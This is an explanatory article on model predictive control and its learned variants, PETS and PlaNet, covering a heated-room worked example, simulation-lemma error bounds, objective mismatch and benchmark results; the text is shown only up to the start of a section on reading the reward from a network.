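# Learned world models as model predictive control: PlaNet, Dreamer and MuZero

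## Model predictive control and the parts it is made of

Model predictive control (MPC) is a way of controlling a machine or process by repeatedly planning a short way ahead. At every step, the controller uses a model of the system to predict where several candidate plans would lead and scores each one. It carries out the first action of the best plan, discards the rest of that plan, then measures the system again and replans. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used MPC since the 1980s, and it later spread to power systems and cars. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to the optimal control and operations research of the 1960s and 1970s. He traces the name to chemical process control, where "predictive" referred to taking the system's future into account while acting in the present.

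In textbook model predictive control, an engineer designs every part of the controller. Since the late 2010s, machine learning researchers have built systems that keep much of this scheme but replace some of the parts with trained neural networks. PlaNet and Dreamer learn to control simulated bodies from camera images. MuZero learns to play chess, Go and Atari games without a copy of the rules to use in its search. Researchers call the learned model inside such a system a world model.

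When an engineer writes the score by hand, anyone can read the formula to see what the controller will try to achieve. When a learned network computes the score instead, there is no such formula to read, and the highest-scoring plan may differ from the one the engineer's own formula would have picked. Finding which part of the controller introduces this difference requires first identifying its parts.

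### A heated room

A room has one electric heater. In each step the room cools by 1 °C if the heater is off and warms by 2 °C if it is on. The designer wants the room at about 21 °C without wasting electricity, so the cost of each step is the squared difference between the temperature reached and 21, plus 2 if the heater ran. The room is now at 19 °C and the controller plans two steps ahead, so it has four plans to compare.

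| Plan | Temperatures reached | Cost of step 1 | Cost of step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 21, 23 | 0 + 2 | 4 + 2 | 8 |
| on, off | 21, 20 | 0 + 2 | 1 | 3 |
| off, on | 18, 20 | 9 | 1 + 2 | 12 |
| off, off | 18, 17 | 9 | 16 | 25 |

The lowest-cost plan is "on, off". The controller runs the heater for one step, discards the rest of the plan, measures 21 °C and plans again. From 21 °C the lowest-cost plan is "off, on", with a cost of 4, so the heater stays off and the room cools to 20 °C. From there the best plan is again "on, off", and its first step warms the room to 22 °C. From 22 °C the best plan is "off, off", and its first step returns the room to 21 °C. The temperature then keeps cycling through 20, 22 and 21 °C until something disturbs it. This cycle follows from the model and the cost, without anyone having specified it.

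Replanning changes nothing in this undisturbed run, because the controller always ends up choosing the action it had discarded. Replanning helps when the model is wrong. Suppose the heater has aged and now adds only 1 °C per step, while the model still uses 2. From 19 °C the controller picks "on, off" as before, and the room reaches 20 °C instead of 21. If the controller stuck to its plan, it would then switch the heater off and the room would fall back to 19 °C, for a real cost of 7 over the two steps. Replanning from 20 °C makes it heat again, for a real cost of 5, the lowest any two-step plan could achieve with the weak heater. After that the room alternates between 20 and 21 °C, staying within a degree of the target even though the model's prediction is wrong every time the heater runs.

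Control theorists call this tolerance of a faulty model inherent robustness. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the two fields, cites proofs of inherent robustness even for controllers whose model ignores uncertainty. These proofs hold only under certain conditions, and any controller will fail if its model is bad enough.

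A bang-bang thermostat switches the heater on below a set temperature and off above it, without comparing possible futures. In this room, the two-step planner heats whenever the temperature is below 20.5 °C and leaves the heater off above that. A thermostat set to 20.5 °C would therefore act just like the planner, and someone watching only the heater could not tell which of the two was controlling it.

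The difference shows when the task changes. If electricity becomes expensive, the designer might raise the charge for running the heater from 2 to 20. At 20 °C, the plan "on, off" then has a cost of 21 and "off, off" has a cost of 13, so the planner stops heating at that temperature as soon as the formula includes the new charge. The thermostat keeps heating at 20 °C until someone works out that the threshold should now be about 19.3 °C and turns the dial.

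### The parts and who supplies them

Written generally, the controller solves a small optimisation problem at each step. Let $s$ be its estimate of the present state, $x_k$ the state it predicts for $k$ steps ahead, $u_k$ the action it plans for that moment, and $N$ the horizon, the number of steps in the plan. Slightly simplified from the form in which Reiter and colleagues give it, the problem is

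$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \; + \; \bar V(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0 = s, \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k), \qquad h(x_k,u_k) \ge 0.$$

Here $f$ is the dynamics model, $\ell$ the stage cost, $\bar V$ the terminal cost and $h$ the constraints. For the heated room, with $u = 1$ for on and $u = 0$ for off, the model is $f(T,u) = T - 1 + 3u$, the stage cost is $(f(T,u) - 21)^2 + 2u$, the terminal cost is zero and $N$ is 2. The controller finds the best sequence, applies $u_0$ and solves the problem again from the next state.

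The *state estimate* $s$ was trivial in the example because the thermometer measured the whole state. Sensors in real plants seldom do. In a real room, for example, the walls also store heat, and no sensor measures their temperature. Engineers therefore build a state observer, such as the well-known Kalman filter, which uses recent measurements and actions to estimate the quantities the model needs. In classical MPC, these quantities usually have a physical meaning, such as a temperature or a velocity. This lets a designer define a cost or a speed limit directly on a velocity, which isn't possible with an entry in a learned state vector that has no assigned physical meaning.

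An engineer either derives the *dynamics model* from physics or fits it to data from the plant. Learning a model from data is therefore not new in MPC, and does not by itself make a controller a different kind of controller. Most models in use are deterministic, so they leave out the randomness in the real system. Stochastic MPC plans for a spread of outcomes, and robust MPC plans for the worst case in a bounded set, but both take more computation.

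The designer chooses the *stage cost*. Often it penalises the distance from a target, which engineers call tracking. In economic MPC it measures the quantity of interest itself, such as energy, money or the yield of a process. The room's cost combines both. Reiter and colleagues point out that the stage cost inside the optimisation need not be the cost the designer ultimately cares about. Engineers sometimes substitute an approximation that the solver handles better, because they judge the controller by its performance on the real plant. A planner's objective can therefore differ from the designer's even without a neural network, though in this case a person chose the substitute and others can read it and object to it.

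The *terminal cost* stands for everything that happens after the plan ends. In the room example, a controller that plans one step ahead at 20.3 °C leaves the heater off, because that costs 2.89 and heating costs 3.69. A controller that plans two steps ahead turns the heater on, because "on, off" costs 3.78 and "off, on" costs 4.98. The heater will have to run soon in either case, and the total cost is lower if it runs now. The one-step planner makes the same decision if its terminal cost equals the lowest possible cost of the next step, which is 0.09 from the 22.3 °C that heating leads to and 2.09 from the 19.3 °C that waiting leads to. Bertsekas states the general result that planning several steps ahead is the same as planning one step with the lowest achievable cost of the remaining steps as the terminal cost. A good terminal cost therefore allows a short horizon, but many controllers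 set the terminal cost to zero and use a longer horizon instead.

*Constraints* can limit the action or the state. Limits on the action are mostly physical, such as the heater's maximum power, which the hardware would enforce even if the controller ignored it. Limits on the state are more like strong preferences, and sometimes no plan can meet them. Suppose the designer forbids temperatures above 24 °C and the sun heats the room to 27 °C. Even with the heater off, the room will be at 26 °C after one step and 25 °C after two, so no two-step plan satisfies the constraint and the solver can't give the controller an action. Engineers therefore often replace such a limit with a term in the score that heavily penalizes breaking it. If the penalty has the right form and enough weight, as Reiter and colleagues note, the best plan still respects the limit whenever any plan can.

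Computing power is the main limit on the length of the *horizon*. With two possible actions at each step, the number of plans doubles with every added step and exceeds a million at twenty steps. Beyond toy problems, the *optimiser* therefore has to find a good plan without trying them all. One family of methods follows the slope of the cost. Its computing time typically grows only in proportion to the horizon, but it needs a model with usable derivatives. Outside special cases such as linear models with quadratic costs, it guarantees no more than a local optimum, a plan that no small change would improve.

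The other family relies on sampling. Random shooting draws many action sequences at random, simulates them all and keeps the best one. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws a batch, adjusts the sampling distribution to fit the best few, and repeats. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages over the sequences, giving more weight to the better ones. Sampling works poorly with long horizons and with actions that have many components, but it only needs a model that can simulate forward quickly, which a neural network can do.

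### Rewards, returns and values

PlaNet, Dreamer and MuZero come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains programs by trial and error using a numerical signal. RL differs from control engineering more in vocabulary than in mathematics. Control engineers minimise a cost, while RL researchers maximise a reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed. The plan "on, off" from 19 °C has a cost of 3, or a reward of −3, and is the best plan either way. Reiter and colleagues use costs throughout their survey and rewrite the standard RL algorithms to match.

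The *return* is the total of all rewards from now on, usually with a *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ keeps the sum of rewards finite when the steps never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, and to infinity if $\gamma$ is 1. MPC usually doesn't need a discount, because the planner only sums rewards up to the horizon, and Bertsekas gives 1 as the usual choice of $\gamma$ for MPC.

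A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The thermostat is a policy. The whole MPC controller is also a policy, since it takes in a state and outputs an action. It computes each action on demand, whereas a trained policy network stores the mapping from states to actions in its weights. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state if that policy acts from there on.

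For the two-step controller of the heated room one can work the value out. From 21 °C the costs run 1, 3, 0 and then repeat, and with a discount of 0.9 they add up to about 13.65, so the value of 21 °C is −13.65. The value of 19 °C follows without any new summing. The first step from there costs 2 and leads to 21 °C, so the value is $-2 + 0.9 \times (-13.65)$, or about −14.29. This way of getting the value of one state from the value of the next is the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy in a deterministic world it reads

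$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') \,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Most of RL consists of ways to approximate the solution from experience. With the sign reversed, $V^*$ is also the ideal terminal cost for a planner, which is how learned value functions found their way into MPC.

Control engineering and reinforcement learning (RL) differ not only in vocabulary but also in how the planner evaluates states. In control, the planner has the cost as a formula and can apply it to any state the model predicts, including states the plant has never been in. In the standard RL setting, a program receives only a numerical reward after each action, for what actually happened. To plan, it also needs rewards for things that have not happened, so someone has to give it the reward formula or train a network to predict the rewards.

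### Reward, intent and three questions

The reward a designer writes can differ from what the designer intended, and a flawless optimiser then makes the outcome worse. For example, a heating controller whose cost function has no term for whether anyone is home will keep the house at 21 °C while the family is away for a week in January. Similarly, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture many and still lose.

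The reward as written can also differ from what the system pursues. Suppose a network has learned the heating cost from a winter's log in which the room never got above 22 °C. The log does not constrain the network's output at 25 °C. If that output happens to be close to zero, a planner with a long enough horizon will heat the room to 25 °C and try to hold it there, although the designer's formula assigns a cost of 16 to every such step. This can happen even if the designer wrote exactly what they meant, and either gap can exist without the other. The mismatch between reward and intent is an old problem that affects hand-written controllers as much as learned ones. The gap between reward and pursuit is the one that may widen as networks take over the parts of MPC, and three questions help to locate it in any given system.

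1. Does the designer's formula still compute the score?
2. Does the score rank plans as the designer's reward would?
3. Does the score follow when the designer changes the reward?

Anyone who can read the code can answer the first question. For the heated room, the answer is yes. For other systems it may be "in part", since a planner can add up hand-written stage costs up to the horizon and use a network to estimate the cost beyond it.

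The second question has to be answered by measurement. Only the order of the plans matters, so multiplying every cost by ten would change nothing. Some error is also tolerable, because the controller executes only the first action. From 19 °C, the best plan that begins with heating costs 3 and the best that begins without it costs 12, so a learned score could be off by as much as 4 on every plan and the heater would still come on. A yes to the first question does not guarantee a yes to the second. With the aged heater, the designer's own formula computed every score, but from predicted temperatures that the room would never reach. It ranked "on, off" ahead of "on, on", but at the temperatures the weak heater really produces, "on, off" costs 7 and "on, on" costs 5.

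The third requires an experiment in which we change the reward and see what the controller does next. Reiter and colleagues, in a table of practical differences that they call simplified, list adaptability as inherent to MPC and as requiring retraining for RL. Consistent with the table, the planner in the heated room adapted without retraining when the price of electricity rose. A network that has learned the old cost keeps producing it until someone trains the network on the new one, however good its planner is. This problem can't be detected from good behaviour before the change. The thermostat at 20.5 °C, for example, agreed with the designer's cost at every temperature until the price changed.

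## Learning the dynamics while the cost stays hand-written

System identification means fitting a dynamics model to data. Suppose an engineer knows that the heated room loses a fixed amount of heat per step and that the heater adds a fixed amount, but doesn't know either number. The model is then $T' = T - a + bu$, where $T'$ is the next temperature and $u$ is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The engineer switches the heater on and off for a day, logs the temperatures and picks the $a$ and $b$ that minimize the squared prediction errors. If the room cools by about 1 °C per step with the heater off and warms by about 2 °C with it on, the fit gives $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. After the heater has aged, fitting the model to a new log gives $b = 2$. With the updated model and the same cost formula, the planner correctly ranks "on, on" first from 19 °C.

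Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) explain in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that classical system identification assumes that experiments cover every relevant state and action, that data are practically unlimited, and that the resulting model is good enough everywhere to serve any task. None of these assumptions holds for a robot that learns while it works, because its data come from its own attempts at one task and cluster along the routes to that goal. Reiter and colleagues note that researchers often count MPC that learns its model online as a kind of model-based reinforcement learning.

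### PILCO

With few data, many different functions fit the same observations. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) warned in *PILCO* that a learner that settles on one of them will make essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data, with full confidence. They called this problem model bias. To address it, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for each prediction, with more variance where data are scarce.

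The cost stayed a formula:

$$c(x) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\|x - x_{\text{target}}\|^2/\sigma_c^2\right).$$

The cost is 0 at the target and approaches 1 far from it, and $\sigma_c$ sets how quickly. PILCO computed the expected cost over the whole predicted spread of states, then adjusted the parameters of a policy to lower it. It optimised the policy between trials and kept it fixed during them, so PILCO was not itself MPC. It needed a total of 17.5 seconds of experience on a real cart-pole, where a cart has to swing up a hanging pendulum and balance it, and about 30 seconds on a simulated unicycle.

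### PETS, step by step

Gaussian processes require much more computation as the data and the number of state variables grow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaced them with neural networks and planned at run time. Its system, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), is MPC in which little besides the dynamics model is learned. After one trial of random actions, PETS works as follows.

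1. PETS trains five networks, each on its own random resample of all the transitions recorded so far. From a state and an action, each network predicts a mean and a variance for the change in the state. The variance represents randomness in the system itself, and disagreement between the networks represents a lack of data.
2. At each moment of control, CEM proposes a batch of action sequences.
3. For every sequence, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to a network. The network draws the particle's next state from its predicted distribution, then the next, up to the horizon. This is trajectory sampling.
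4. PETS applies the designer's reward formula to every predicted state and action, adds up the rewards along each trajectory and averages over the particles.
5. CEM uses these scores to propose better sequences. After a few rounds, PETS executes the first action of the result, records what happened and plans again. It retrains the networks after each trial.

CEM keeps a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ for the action at each step $k$ of the plan. It draws $N$ sequences from these distributions, keeps the best $M$, and sets $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ to the mean and variance of the actions in those $M$. The next batch therefore clusters around plans that scored well. For the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Lambert and colleagues used 500 sequences of 30 actions, kept the best 50 and ran five rounds. With 20 particles per sequence, that comes to 1.5 million one-step predictions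 for a single action. Chua and colleagues tested CEM on the half-cheetah with the simulator itself as the model. It earned significantly more reward than random shooting when both used 2,500 sequences.

The main experiments compared PETS with other methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a cart-pole, reaching and pushing an object with a robot arm, and running with a half-cheetah. On all four, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a widely used method that trains a policy without a model, in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah it needed 125 times less data than PPO and 8 times less than SAC, a model-free method that uses data more efficiently. The learning curves average ten runs but plot the highest reward reached so far in each, so any later decline in performance doesn't appear. Chua and colleagues also tested different types of model and different ways of carrying uncertainty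 through the plan. Probabilistic ensembles did best on every task but the cart-pole, and single deterministic networks did worst. The way uncertainty was carried through the plan made little difference.

PETS did not match SAC on every task. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the new method it introduces earned almost four times PETS's return on Walker2d, a simulated walker, and slightly less than SAC earned after far more training. PETS therefore reached roughly a quarter of SAC's return on this task, though developers of a new method have little reason to tune the old one carefully.

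### Small errors over a long plan

PETS never gets the reward formula wrong, but it applies the formula to states that a network predicted. The simulation lemma, a result that goes back to Kearns and Singh, limits how far off the total can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the model's rewards, and $\epsilon_T$ the largest error in its next-state probabilities, counted as the sum of the absolute differences. For any policy run for $H$ steps without discounting, the lemma bounds the gap between the real value $V$ and the value $\hat V$ in the model:

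$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \epsilon_R H + \epsilon_T \frac{H(H-1)}{4}.$$

A hand-written reward makes $\epsilon_R$ zero, which removes the first term. The second term grows with the square of the horizon. The model misplaces at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability in each step, so by step $t$ at most $t\,\epsilon_T/2$ is misplaced, and the expected reward at that step is off by at most the same amount. Summing these bounds from $t = 0$ to $H - 1$ gives the formula.

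Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts some errors twice, because probability that has already gone astray can't do so again. At least $(1 - \epsilon_T/2)^t$ of it is still in the right place at step $t$. With a correct reward, their bound is

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; H - \frac{2}{\epsilon_T}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon_T}{2}\right)^{H}\right].$$

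The table works out both bounds for a model that misplaces 1% of the probability in each step ($\epsilon_T = 0.02$).

| Horizon | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | The latter as a share of the largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 4% |
| 30 | 4.35 | 3.97 | 13% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 | 90% |

These are worst cases, and most plans will do better. But Lobel and Parr show that the possible loss is twice the bound for a policy chosen because it is the best in the model. The model's value estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the policy that is actually best.

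The lemma compares probabilities, which suits games better than machines. A deterministic model that is always off by a hundredth of a degree puts all its probability on the wrong state, and the bound becomes useless. For continuous states it makes more sense to follow distances. If each prediction is off by at most $\delta$, and the model stretches any difference between two states by at most a factor $L$ per step, the error after $k$ steps is at most

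$$\delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

In the heated room $L$ is 1, so the error grows in proportion to the number of steps and can reach 30 times $\delta$ after 30 steps. In a system that damps differences, with $L = 0.9$, it stays below 10 times $\delta$. With $L = 1.1$, as for a pole starting to fall, it can reach about 165 times $\delta$. Even with replanning, every score still includes the errors accumulated over a whole horizon.

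Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost amplifies the effect of model errors, because it favors plans whose cost the model underestimates. Imagine 1,000 plans with a real cost of 10 and one with a real cost of 8, and a model whose cost estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate among the thousand will typically be about 6.8, so the planner will usually pass over the better plan. Researchers call this model exploitation. It need not be severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and suggests that a short horizon and constant replanning explain this. Dream-MPC learns its reward as well as its dynamics, so the result is only indirect evidence about PETS.

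### Better prediction, worse control

If wrong predictions cause bad plans, better predictions ought to cure them. Lambert and colleagues tested this and found the connection surprisingly loose. PETS trains its networks to maximise the likelihood of the recorded transitions,

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i),$$

and no reward appears in that expression. The planner then maximises reward. Lambert and colleagues call the gap between these two goals objective mismatch.

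They trained 1,000 models of the cart-pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah. For each model, they measured the likelihood of its one-step predictions and the reward that a PETS-style planner earned with it over ten trials. More accurate models tended to lead to higher reward when accuracy was measured on recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data spread over the whole range of states. During training on the cart-pole, the reward earned with the probabilistic models peaked well before their error on held-out data stopped falling.

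In a third experiment, they started with a cart-pole model that let the planner earn 176 points out of a maximum of about 180. They searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions hardly changed except around one moment. The experiment shows that an accurate model can still lead to poor control, but because the changes were sought deliberately, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

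Likelihood gives every recorded transition the same weight, but errors on some transitions affect control more than errors on others. A room model that is badly wrong above 30 °C will score poorly on data from all temperatures, yet do no harm in a room that stays near 21 °C. A pole-balancing controller, however, can fail because of one small model error at the moment when it has to catch the pole.

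Later systems show the same effect. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that prediction errors kept falling, even over several steps, while the return of a CEM planner could rise and then collapse. The planner worked in a learned latent state, so the dynamics may not be the only cause. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that planning helped one method and hurt another, although their models were similarly accurate.

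### Repairs

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed many proposed solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but still described the best way to learn a model as an unresolved question.

Ensembles are the most established fix, but how much they protect depends on the designer's cost or reward formula. Suppose the target is 21 °C and five networks predict 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 °C for the same plan. The average prediction is on target, so its squared tracking cost is 0. PETS instead averages the five networks' costs, which gives 2, so the squared cost already penalizes disagreement. If the reward were proportional to a runner's speed, the average reward would equal the reward of the average speed, and disagreement would not be penalized.

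An explicit uncertainty penalty addresses that problem by subtracting a multiple of the networks' disagreement from every plan's score. The designer has to choose the multiple, and if it is too large, the controller avoids good plans merely because they are unfamiliar. The penalty also misses errors that all the networks share. Chua and colleagues had to put limits on the variances the networks predicted, which otherwise collapsed to zero or exploded outside the training data.

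Another approach changes the training loss. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes value-aware learning, in which a prediction error counts for more if it changes the estimated value more. Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler version that gave more weight to transitions near the best route. It learned the cart-pole from less data but required the best route in advance. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds the reward to the dynamics loss, which biases predictions towards good outcomes to encourage exploration. It does not prove that its practical version converges, and it acknowledges that its schedule for the bias may be too simple. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) trains on multi-step predictions with scoring that tolerates outliers, and leaves values and rewards out of the loss. I expect leaving them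 out to matter when the task changes, since a model weighted for one reward has used its capacity on the states that reward made important.

Engineers can also leave the model wrong and adjust the cost to compensate. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) tunes the parameters of an MPC cost this way, using reinforcement learning. The controller may then perform better on the real plant, but the cost it minimizes is no longer the one the designer wrote.

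The best recent evidence that the plain recipe can work comes from an 11.5-ton hydraulic excavator. In *Precision at Speed*, Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026) trained a PETS-type ensemble from scratch on the machine to make its arm follow given paths through the air. They trained the networks on ten-step predictions, so that the loss included compounding errors, and planned 1.2 seconds ahead with MPPI. After 40 minutes on the machine, the mean distance from the path was below one centimetre under each of three hand-written rewards. Their planner used only the ensemble's average prediction, and they list using its disagreement for cautious planning as an open question. They made only one training run per reward, and the experiments involved no contact with soil.

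### Three answers for a learned dynamics model

In PETS and on the excavator, the designer's formula still computes the whole score from the predicted states, without a network in between. An uncertainty penalty adds a term, but that term is also hand-written. This changes only when reinforcement learning tunes the cost.

Even with a hand-written cost, errors in the dynamics model can put plans in the wrong order. A single wrong number was enough to do this in the aged heater example, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some reversal of this kind is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies.

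A change to the reward takes effect at the next planning step. Canales and colleagues tested this by running each of their three trained models under all three rewards, without retraining. On ordinary targets, all nine combinations had a mean error of about one centimetre, and accuracy depended mainly on the reward used for planning, though the choice of model mattered slightly at the fastest pace. In another test, they kept one model fixed and changed only how the formula rewarded progress along the path. With a large bonus for progress, the arm cut corners. They corrected this without changing the model by multiplying the bonus by a factor that shrinks as the arm strays, and the arm then followed the path at a similar speed.

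The new reward may still send the controller to states that the model's training data barely covers. Lambert and colleagues trained cart-pole models with the goal in the middle of the track, then moved the goal without retraining. The planner performed well for nearby goals but worse as the goal moved further away, because the training data was concentrated around the middle. A change in the machine is even harder to handle, since editing the reward can't correct the learned dynamics. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often tolerable on a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

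## PlaNet: learning the state and the reward

PETS is given physical measurements, such as joint angles and velocities, and a formula for computing reward from them. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, short for Deep Planning Network, which is given neither. It receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image at each step and a reward after each action, and from these it has to learn where the simulated body is, how it moves and what earns reward.

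A reward formula that refers to a quantity such as velocity is hard to use with a learned state, because no entry in the learned state vector is the velocity. The designer could train a separate network to recover the velocity from the vector, but that requires recordings of the true velocity. PlaNet instead trains a network, the reward head, to predict the reward directly from the learned state.

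### The recurrent state-space model

A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and in one of PlaNet's tasks a cart can roll out of the picture altogether. The state therefore has to combine information from many images. PlaNet does this with a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which splits the latent state into a deterministic vector $h_t$ and a random vector $s_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim p(s_t \mid h_t).$$

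Here $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action and $f$ is a recurrent neural network with 200 units. A second network uses $h_t$ to compute a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 30 entries of $s_t$, and the model draws the entries from those distributions. Two more networks use both $h_t$ and $s_t$, one to reconstruct the image and the other to predict the reward.

While PlaNet acts, the model works much like a Kalman filter. It first predicts a distribution for $s_t$, called the prior, from the past alone. When the new image $o_t$ arrives, an encoder combines it with $h_t$ to produce a corrected distribution $q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, called the posterior. During planning there are no future images, so the model uses only the prior.

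Information from the images reaches $h_t$ only through the sampled vector $s_t$. Hafner and colleagues added this restriction because the networks could otherwise pass an image directly to its reconstruction.

They also tested whether the state needs both a random and a deterministic part. With a purely random state, it is hard to retain information over many steps. A purely deterministic state predicts only one future, which they argue makes its errors easy for a planner to exploit. The full model did better than either alternative on all six tasks, and PlaNet did not learn at all without the random part. They suggest that the random part helps because the tasks look random when the full starting state can't be observed, or because the noise gives plans a safety margin, but they did not test these explanations.

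### The training loss

PlaNet trains all these networks together on recorded sequences of images, actions and rewards. Ideally it would maximise the probability that the model assigns to the recorded images and rewards. Computing that probability would mean averaging over every possible sequence of latent states, which is not feasible, so PlaNet maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\ln p(o_t \mid h_t,s_t) + \ln p(r_t \mid h_t,s_t) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t \mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(s_t \mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

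The symbol $\mathbb{E}_q$ stands for an average over latent states drawn from the encoder. In practice, one draw per step is enough.

The first term is larger when the model reconstructs the image more accurately. The model treats every colour value as Gaussian with a variance of 1, so this term is the negative squared error, up to constants. The second term does the same for the reward and equals $-\tfrac12 (r_t - \hat r_t)^2$ up to a constant, where $\hat r_t$ is the output of the reward head. The reward head is therefore trained by ordinary regression on the rewards PlaNet has received.

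The third term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. It trains the dynamics by pulling the prediction made before an image towards the estimate made after it. It also discourages the encoder from storing details that the dynamics can't predict. PlaNet applies no penalty when the divergence is below 3 nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms.

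An image contains 12,288 colour values, while the reward is a single number. In the loss as Hafner and colleagues write it, an error of 1 in the reward counts no more than an error of 1 in one colour value of one pixel. Only the reward term gives extra weight to a small object that decides the reward, such as a ball that has to land in a cup.

The KL term trains the model to predict only one step ahead, but the planner uses predictions up to a dozen steps ahead. Hafner and colleagues therefore proposed *latent overshooting*, which also trains predictions several steps ahead to match what the encoder later infers. It helped other model designs but slightly lowered the RSSM's performance, so the final version of PlaNet leaves it out.

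### Planning without a policy or a value function

PlaNet plans with CEM, as PETS does. It draws 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, predicts the latent states that each would lead to and adds up the rewards that the head predicts for them:

$$\hat J = \sum_{k=1}^{12} \hat r(h_{t+k}, s_{t+k}).$$

PlaNet refits the sampling distribution to the best 100 sequences and repeats the process for ten rounds. Then it executes the mean first action and, after the next image, restarts the search from scratch.

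PlaNet plans without generating images, which keeps the search fast. It simulates each action sequence once, whereas PETS used 20 particles. One decision takes 120,000 one-step predictions, compared with 1.5 million for PETS on the half-cheetah. PlaNet holds each action for two to eight simulator steps, depending on the task, so a plan of 12 actions covers 24 to 96 steps.

PlaNet learns the state estimate, the dynamics and the stage cost. Its optimiser, fixed horizon and constant replanning are those of ordinary MPC. It has no policy network or value function, and its terminal cost is zero. This makes it the closest of the three main systems to textbook MPC, since Dreamer and MuZero both learn a policy and a value function.

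PlaNet also lacks the ensemble that PETS used to detect unfamiliar states. The random part of the RSSM doesn't replace that ensemble. *ELVIS* (2026), a planner that still uses the RSSM and a reward head, describes the random part as capturing randomness in the system itself, which is different from uncertainty caused by a lack of data.

### Results from pixels

Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet on six simulated control tasks, each scored out of 1,000. For each task, PlaNet began with five episodes of random actions. It then alternated between 100 training updates and one new episode, in which it followed its plans with random noise added to the actions. The table compares PlaNet with published results for D4PG, a strong model-free method that also learned from images, and with the same CEM planner using the true simulator instead of a learned model.

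| Task | PlaNet, 1,000 episodes | D4PG, 100,000 episodes | CEM with the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 821 | 862 | 850 |
| Reacher | 832 | 967 | 964 |
| Cheetah run | 662 | 524 | 656 |
| Finger spin | 700 | 985 | 825 |
| Ball in cup | 930 | 980 | 993 |
| Walker walk | 951 | 968 | 994 |

PlaNet came close to D4PG on most tasks using a hundredth as many episodes. This was notable in 2018 because earlier planners that learned from images had mostly managed simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole or pushing objects with a gripper.

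The gap between the first and last columns roughly measures how much the learned parts lower the score in total. It is largest on the reacher, which earns reward only when its hand overlaps the goal, and on the finger task. But even with a perfect simulator, the planner scored 160 points below D4PG on the finger task, a shortfall that a better model could not fix. Either the search was too weak or the horizon was too short. Hafner and colleagues suggested learning a value function for the rewards beyond the horizon to improve final performance.

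The last column isn't a strict upper limit. On the cheetah task, changing only the planner's settings moved the score with the true simulator from 132 to 837. A horizon of 6 actions was too short, about 8 worked best, and much longer horizons made the search harder. The published scores may also be sensitive to the setup. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020), a comparison of model designs, got different results for PlaNet, though it used different planning settings.

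Two further tests help assess the quality of the learned state. Hafner and colleagues froze a trained model and fitted small networks that recovered most of the true positions and velocities from its latent state, even for predictions well beyond the planning horizon. They also trained a single PlaNet on all six tasks without identifying the task in its input. It learned all of them, though more slowly. Its reward head had to represent six reward functions and select the right one from the images.

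### Reading the reward from a network

PlaNet's planner computes the score using a regression fitted to the rewards in the training data. The designer's formula produced those rewards, but the planner doesn't use it to compute any part of the score.

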